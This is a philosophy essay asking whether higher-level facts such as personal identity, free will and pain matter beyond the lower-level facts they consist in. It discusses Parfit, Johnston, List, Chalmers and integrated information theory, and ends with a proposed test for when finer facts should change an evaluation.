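In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that a person's survival until tomorrow just consists in physical continuity, such as the survival of their brain, and psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link one day to the next. In his view, a person is not a soul or anything else that exists separately from a body and its experiences. If we know which trees grow on a hill and are then told that they form a copse, we learn something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the hill. Similarly, if we know all the facts about someone's physical and psychological continuity and are then told that the person survived, we learn only about the use of a word.

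From this Parfit draws a conclusion about value:

1. Being the same person over time is nothing more than physical and psychological continuity.
2. When a fact consists entirely in others, those others are all that can matter in themselves.
3. So personal identity does not matter in itself. What matters is one or more of the facts it consists in.

Parfit illustrates this with a patient whose brain cells all have a defect that will eventually be fatal. Surgeons can replace every cell with a healthy copy, either gradually, in a hundred operations that each replace a hundredth of the brain, or all at once, by removing all the old cells before inserting any new ones. The patient wakes up with the same new cells and the same memories either way. Suppose we think that people survive only if their brains continue to exist. A brain can survive the gradual replacement of its parts, as a ship can,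 so the patient lives if the cells are replaced gradually and dies if they are replaced all at once. The patient's survival then depends only on the order in which the surgeons remove and insert cells. Parfit thinks this order can't matter in itself, so this kind of death doesn't matter either.

A separate argument supports the same conclusion without step 2. Suppose that each half of someone's brain could support a normal mental life. If surgeons destroy one half and move the other into a new body, the person survives. If they move both halves into separate bodies, two people wake up. They can't both be the original person, and neither has a better claim to be. Yet each has the same relation to the original as the sole survivor had, so Parfit concludes that this relation contains what matters. He compares the case to a community in which every child is born a twin, and children who lose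 their sibling suffer badly. Triplets born there would still have what mattered, which was a sibling, even if their parents worried that none of them had a twin.

### Would anything made of particles still matter?

Mark Johnston rejects step 2 in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* because he thinks it has an absurd consequence. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles. Those facts don't matter in themselves, so by step 2 nothing matters. Johnston argues "from above" instead that lower-level facts can matter because of the higher-level facts they make up. For example, a painting can be valuable even if its paint and canvas are not.

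Kowalczyk's *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) gives an example that favours this direction. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but have a fatty coating. Nobody would think the coating mattered in itself. But if its absence marked the difference between pain and no pain, people would conclude the coating mattered after all.

Parfit replies that he had a closer relation in mind than the one between people and particles. If we knew all the facts about someone's physical and psychological continuity, and understood the concept of a person, we could work out whether they had survived. We could not work out everything important about a person from how the particles in their body move, because we would also need sciences such as biology and psychology. Step 2 applies only where the higher-level fact redescribes facts we already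 have. For example, a traveller who is always seasick on the English Channel, and asks whether seasickness counts as pain, already knows what will happen and is asking whether the word "pain" applies, whereas a patient who asks whether an operation will hurt doesn't yet know what will happen.

Johnston answered in a later book that we can't establish Parfit's view of persons by reflecting on concepts. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, agrees, and points out that Parfit thought good evidence of reincarnation would have counted in favour of souls. This seems less damaging than Hidalgo thinks. It took evidence to rule out souls, but once we have done so, and the surgeons have told us which cells they replaced and when, there is no further experiment to do. Kowalczyk raises a more awkward objection, that all the facts about continuity seem compatible with there being no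 lasting persons. If so, the principle that connects continuity to persons may be more than a rule about words.

Parfit's reply also depends on who does the working out. In 2001 David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued that an ideal reasoner could deduce ordinary facts, such as those about water, from a complete description of physics and conscious experience, using only its grasp of the concepts. For a machine with a fine enough model, a friendship might then relate to particles and experiences much as a copse relates to trees. Step 2 would apply to nearly everything, and perhaps only experience would still matter in itself.

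Hidalgo accepts something close to this. He defends a view that Mark Siderits developed from Buddhist philosophy, on which persons and other composite things are useful fictions, but the painfulness of a sensation is one of the basic constituents of the world. The view avoids nihilism because it holds that pain is bad in itself. But it also implies that promises, rights and loyalty to friends matter only as conventions that reduce suffering or increase pleasure. And it requires painfulness to be basic, although no physical theory includes it among the basic things.

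Parfit needs an independent reason to think the lower-level facts are unimportant. Otherwise, as Kowalczyk says of such arguments, an opponent can reverse the argument and conclude that those facts must matter because identity does. Johnston has to explain why a boundary deserves weight when crossing it changes nothing else. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) he answers that boundaries can follow our deepest practical concerns, and that if those concerns survive criticism, the boundaries are as deep as any. This is a good defence of, say, the line between my debts and yours, but it is less convincing for the brain operations, where it's hard to name any concern that depends on the order of removing and inserting cells.

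### Does coarse-graining give people alternatives?

According to a familiar argument, acting freely requires being able to act otherwise, but only one future can follow from the present in a deterministic world, so nobody in such a world acts freely. The philosopher Christian List replies in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) that determinism concerns physical states, while being able to do something concerns agents. He defines an *agential state* as the state of a person and their surroundings in the terms of our best theory of human action, which describes people by their beliefs, desires and options. Many physical states can realise the same agential state.

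Suppose Ann is in a café, and consider two possible physical histories of the world, *p* and *q*:

```
              11:58            11:59             12:00

Physical      p1 ──────────▶  p2 ──────────▶   p3
              q1 ──────────▶  q2 ──────────▶   q3

┌───▶  orders tea (p3)
Agential      sits down ───▶  deciding ──┤
              (p1 or q1)      (p2 or q2) └───▶  orders coffee (q3)
```

Each physical state leads to exactly one other, so the physical level is deterministic. But the theory of action doesn't distinguish p1 from q1, or p2 from q2, so at the agential level the two histories are the same until 11:59 and then branch. List counts an action as possible for an agent if it occurs in some history that matches the actual one so far at that level. So at 11:59 Ann can order either tea or coffee.

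This branching is a failure of closure. The states p2 and q2 belong to one macrostate but lead to different ones, so Ann's agential history predicts her order less well than her physical history does. If the physical world is deterministic and the agential level were closed, her agential history would determine her order and she would have no alternative. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would undermine free will in his sense. Free will in that sense therefore requires the agential description to lack closure, a property that makes temperature such a good variable.

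The obvious objection is that the alternatives exist only because the description leaves out detail. If Ann is actually in p2, she was always going to order tea, and q2 is just a state she wasn't in. Many earlier attempts to reconcile free will with determinism deny that the past or the laws of nature are fixed, and *No easy compatibilism* reports that many philosophers find this too much to accept. List keeps the past fixed only at the agential level, so for Ann to have ordered coffee, her molecules would have had to be different all along.

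Several critics develop this worry. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List's alternatives are still merely hypothetical, despite List's attempt to avoid this. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses the atomic slit case to argue that physical information can bear on what an agent is able to do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions that List's account requires and concludes that physical determinism rules out acting otherwise. Ann's case shows why this result is hard to avoid once both levels appear in one model. Given p2, the probability that she orders coffee is zero, and adding that she is still deciding can't raise it.

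List answers that physics is the wrong place to look for what an agent can do. When people say that Brutus could have refrained from murdering Caesar, they mean that he could have done so given his capacities as an agent, not given the entire physical history of the world. Decision theory and game theory also give every agent a set of options, and removing an option that nobody would have taken can change the prediction. For example, a tenant may pay the rent on time because the landlord could evict her, although he never does. List thinks we should accept as real whatever our best theories of a subject can't do without, and in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* he applies this to free will. The merging of p2 and q2 doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance either. Even someone who knew that Ann was in p2 would have to agree that the theory of action describes her as still deciding.

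This is a good answer to the charge that the alternatives are an illusion, but it implies that many other systems have alternatives too. An ordinary chess program can be deterministic, yet nobody could explain its play without mentioning the moves that were open to it. By List's reasoning it seems to have alternatives, though few people would blame it for a bad move. List can accept this, because he leans towards treating free will as necessary for responsibility but doesn't claim that it is sufficient. His case also relies on theories of action being indispensable, and a machine that forecast Ann's order from her neurons wouldn't need them to make the forecast. List says that reducing psychology to physics would not automatically remove her alternatives, but that it might if people stopped using psychological descriptions altogether.

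We can still ask whether such alternatives matter, and Parfit's argument applies to that question. He imagines a theory on which a choice is free if nobody has yet discovered what caused it. If we think such ignorance can't affect what someone deserves, he says, we should conclude that this kind of freedom can't either. We can ask the same thing about List's theory, although it isn't about what anyone has discovered. It's hard to see why the possibility of q2 should make Ann more responsible for what she does in p2. People who blame someone usually care more about whether she understood what she was doing, whether anyone forced her, and whether a good reason would have changed her mind.

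### At what grain does pain matter?

With pain, people mostly agree about what matters but disagree about which physical differences affect it. Parfit imagines scientists who see an injured insect wriggle and know everything about its behaviour and nervous system. He thinks that whether the insect is in great pain or feels nothing can't be a question about words. If he is right, even a complete physical description could leave the most important fact unsettled.

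Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what it does: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On this view, a computer whose parts interacted as a person's neurons do would feel the same pain when injured. Chalmers doesn't think experience can be reduced to function, but he argued in 1995 that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. He imagined replacing someone's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour and reports would never change. If their pain faded along the way, they would at some stage sincerely report agony while feeling a slight ache. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

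Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, leads to a different answer. It measures how much a system's physical parts, as a whole, constrain each other's states beyond what they would do separately, and it identifies consciousness with this kind of causal structure. Two simple circuits show that a system's behaviour may not reveal this structure. Each must make a light alternate between on and off for 1,000 steps.

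- **Loop:** two switches, one starting on and the other off, each copy the other's last position at every step. The light shows the position of one of them.
- **Row:** someone sets 1,000 switches in advance to on, off, on, off and so on. At every step each switch copies its neighbour on the left, and the light shows the position of the last one.

The two lights behave identically, but according to IIT the loop has a small amount of consciousness, because its switches affect each other, and the row has none, because influence runs only one way. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that for any network with feedback, there is one without feedback that gives the same outputs over a finite time. They concluded that no experiment based on what subjects do or report could confirm this difference in consciousness. IIT's defenders reply that they can test the theory on people, whose reports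 we have reason to trust, and then extend it to other systems.

A functionalist need not treat the two circuits alike, since their internal organisation differs. Functionalists and supporters of IIT disagree more sharply about an ordinary computer running a detailed simulation of a brain. The software reproduces the brain's functional organisation, but the processor's physical connections are nothing like the brain's. Supporters of IIT therefore conclude that the computer would have hardly any experience, whatever it simulated.

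The theories differ on which grain matters, but the dispute is not between a coarse theory and a fine one. Chalmers's argument applies to organisation at the level of single neurons or finer. IIT uses whichever grouping of parts and length of time step give the most integrated information. In 2016 Erik Hoel and colleagues described small systems that have more integrated information when their elements are grouped than at the finest level, so on IIT the grain that matters for a given system may be fairly coarse.

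For someone who has to act, a behavioural concept such as "shows signs of pain" may therefore group states that differ enormously in value. Suppose an aid worker can relieve either 1,000 simulated animals or 600 living ones, all of which show the same signs of severe pain. The worker is sure that the living animals feel it and gives a probability *p* that the simulated ones do. Helping the simulated animals relieves more pain on average only if

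1,000 × *p* > 600

so *p* must be above 0.6. A more detailed physical model of both groups would not supply *p* by itself, because functionalists and supporters of IIT could agree on every physical detail and still give different figures.

### A test for finer facts

A reasonable test is that finer facts should change an evaluation when they show that microstates in the same macrostate differ in ways the evaluator already cares about. If the microstates don't differ in those ways, the macrostate's value stays the same however an agent changes the details within it.

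Two drivers each run a red light and hit a cyclist. One was reading a text message, and the other was having their first seizure. A witness might describe both collisions in the same words, but people blame only the driver who was reading, because they already cared whether a driver was in control. Learning which neurons moved that driver's thumb would not change the blame.

The test also explains the disagreement over unconscious patients. Before mechanical ventilators came into wide use in the 1950s, breathing, heartbeat and consciousness usually ended within minutes of each other, and "alive" covered all three. Ventilators could keep a patient's lungs and heart working after consciousness was lost for good, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting patients in an irreversible coma as dead. People who valued life mainly for the sake of consciousness now had a reason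 to evaluate these patients differently, whatever they called them, but people who thought it wrong to stop any beating human heart had no such reason, and no medical discovery could show which group had the better values.

Evaluators have to recognise the differences they care about when someone points them out, and they have to have cared about them beforehand. They don't have to list these differences in advance, which may be impossible if concepts such as cruelty are shapeless.

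That last condition fails when learning the facts changes what a person cares about. Parfit reported in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that once he stopped believing in a separately existing self, he worried less about his own death and cared more about other people. He had concluded that no life contained a deeper kind of survival, rather than that some did and others didn't. If his earlier concern rested on a false belief, the change corrected a mistake. Johnston would deny this, because he thinks concern for our own future never depended on a theory of the self, and so doesn't need one to justify it.

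There is some evidence about whether such beliefs change people's concerns. In 2018 Shaun Nichols and colleagues published surveys of several groups, including Tibetan Buddhist monastics, whose tradition denies that there is a lasting self. The monastics reported more fear of the self's annihilation than any other group, and were less willing to give up part of their own lives so that a stranger could live longer. This fits Johnston's view that the concern doesn't rest on metaphysics, and Parfit's suspicion that people can accept his conclusion on reflection and still feel as if it were false.

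An agent meant to respect Parfit's values would have had to choose between the concerns he had before he changed his mind and those he had afterwards. The test provides no basis for that choice, because it takes the evaluator's concerns as given.
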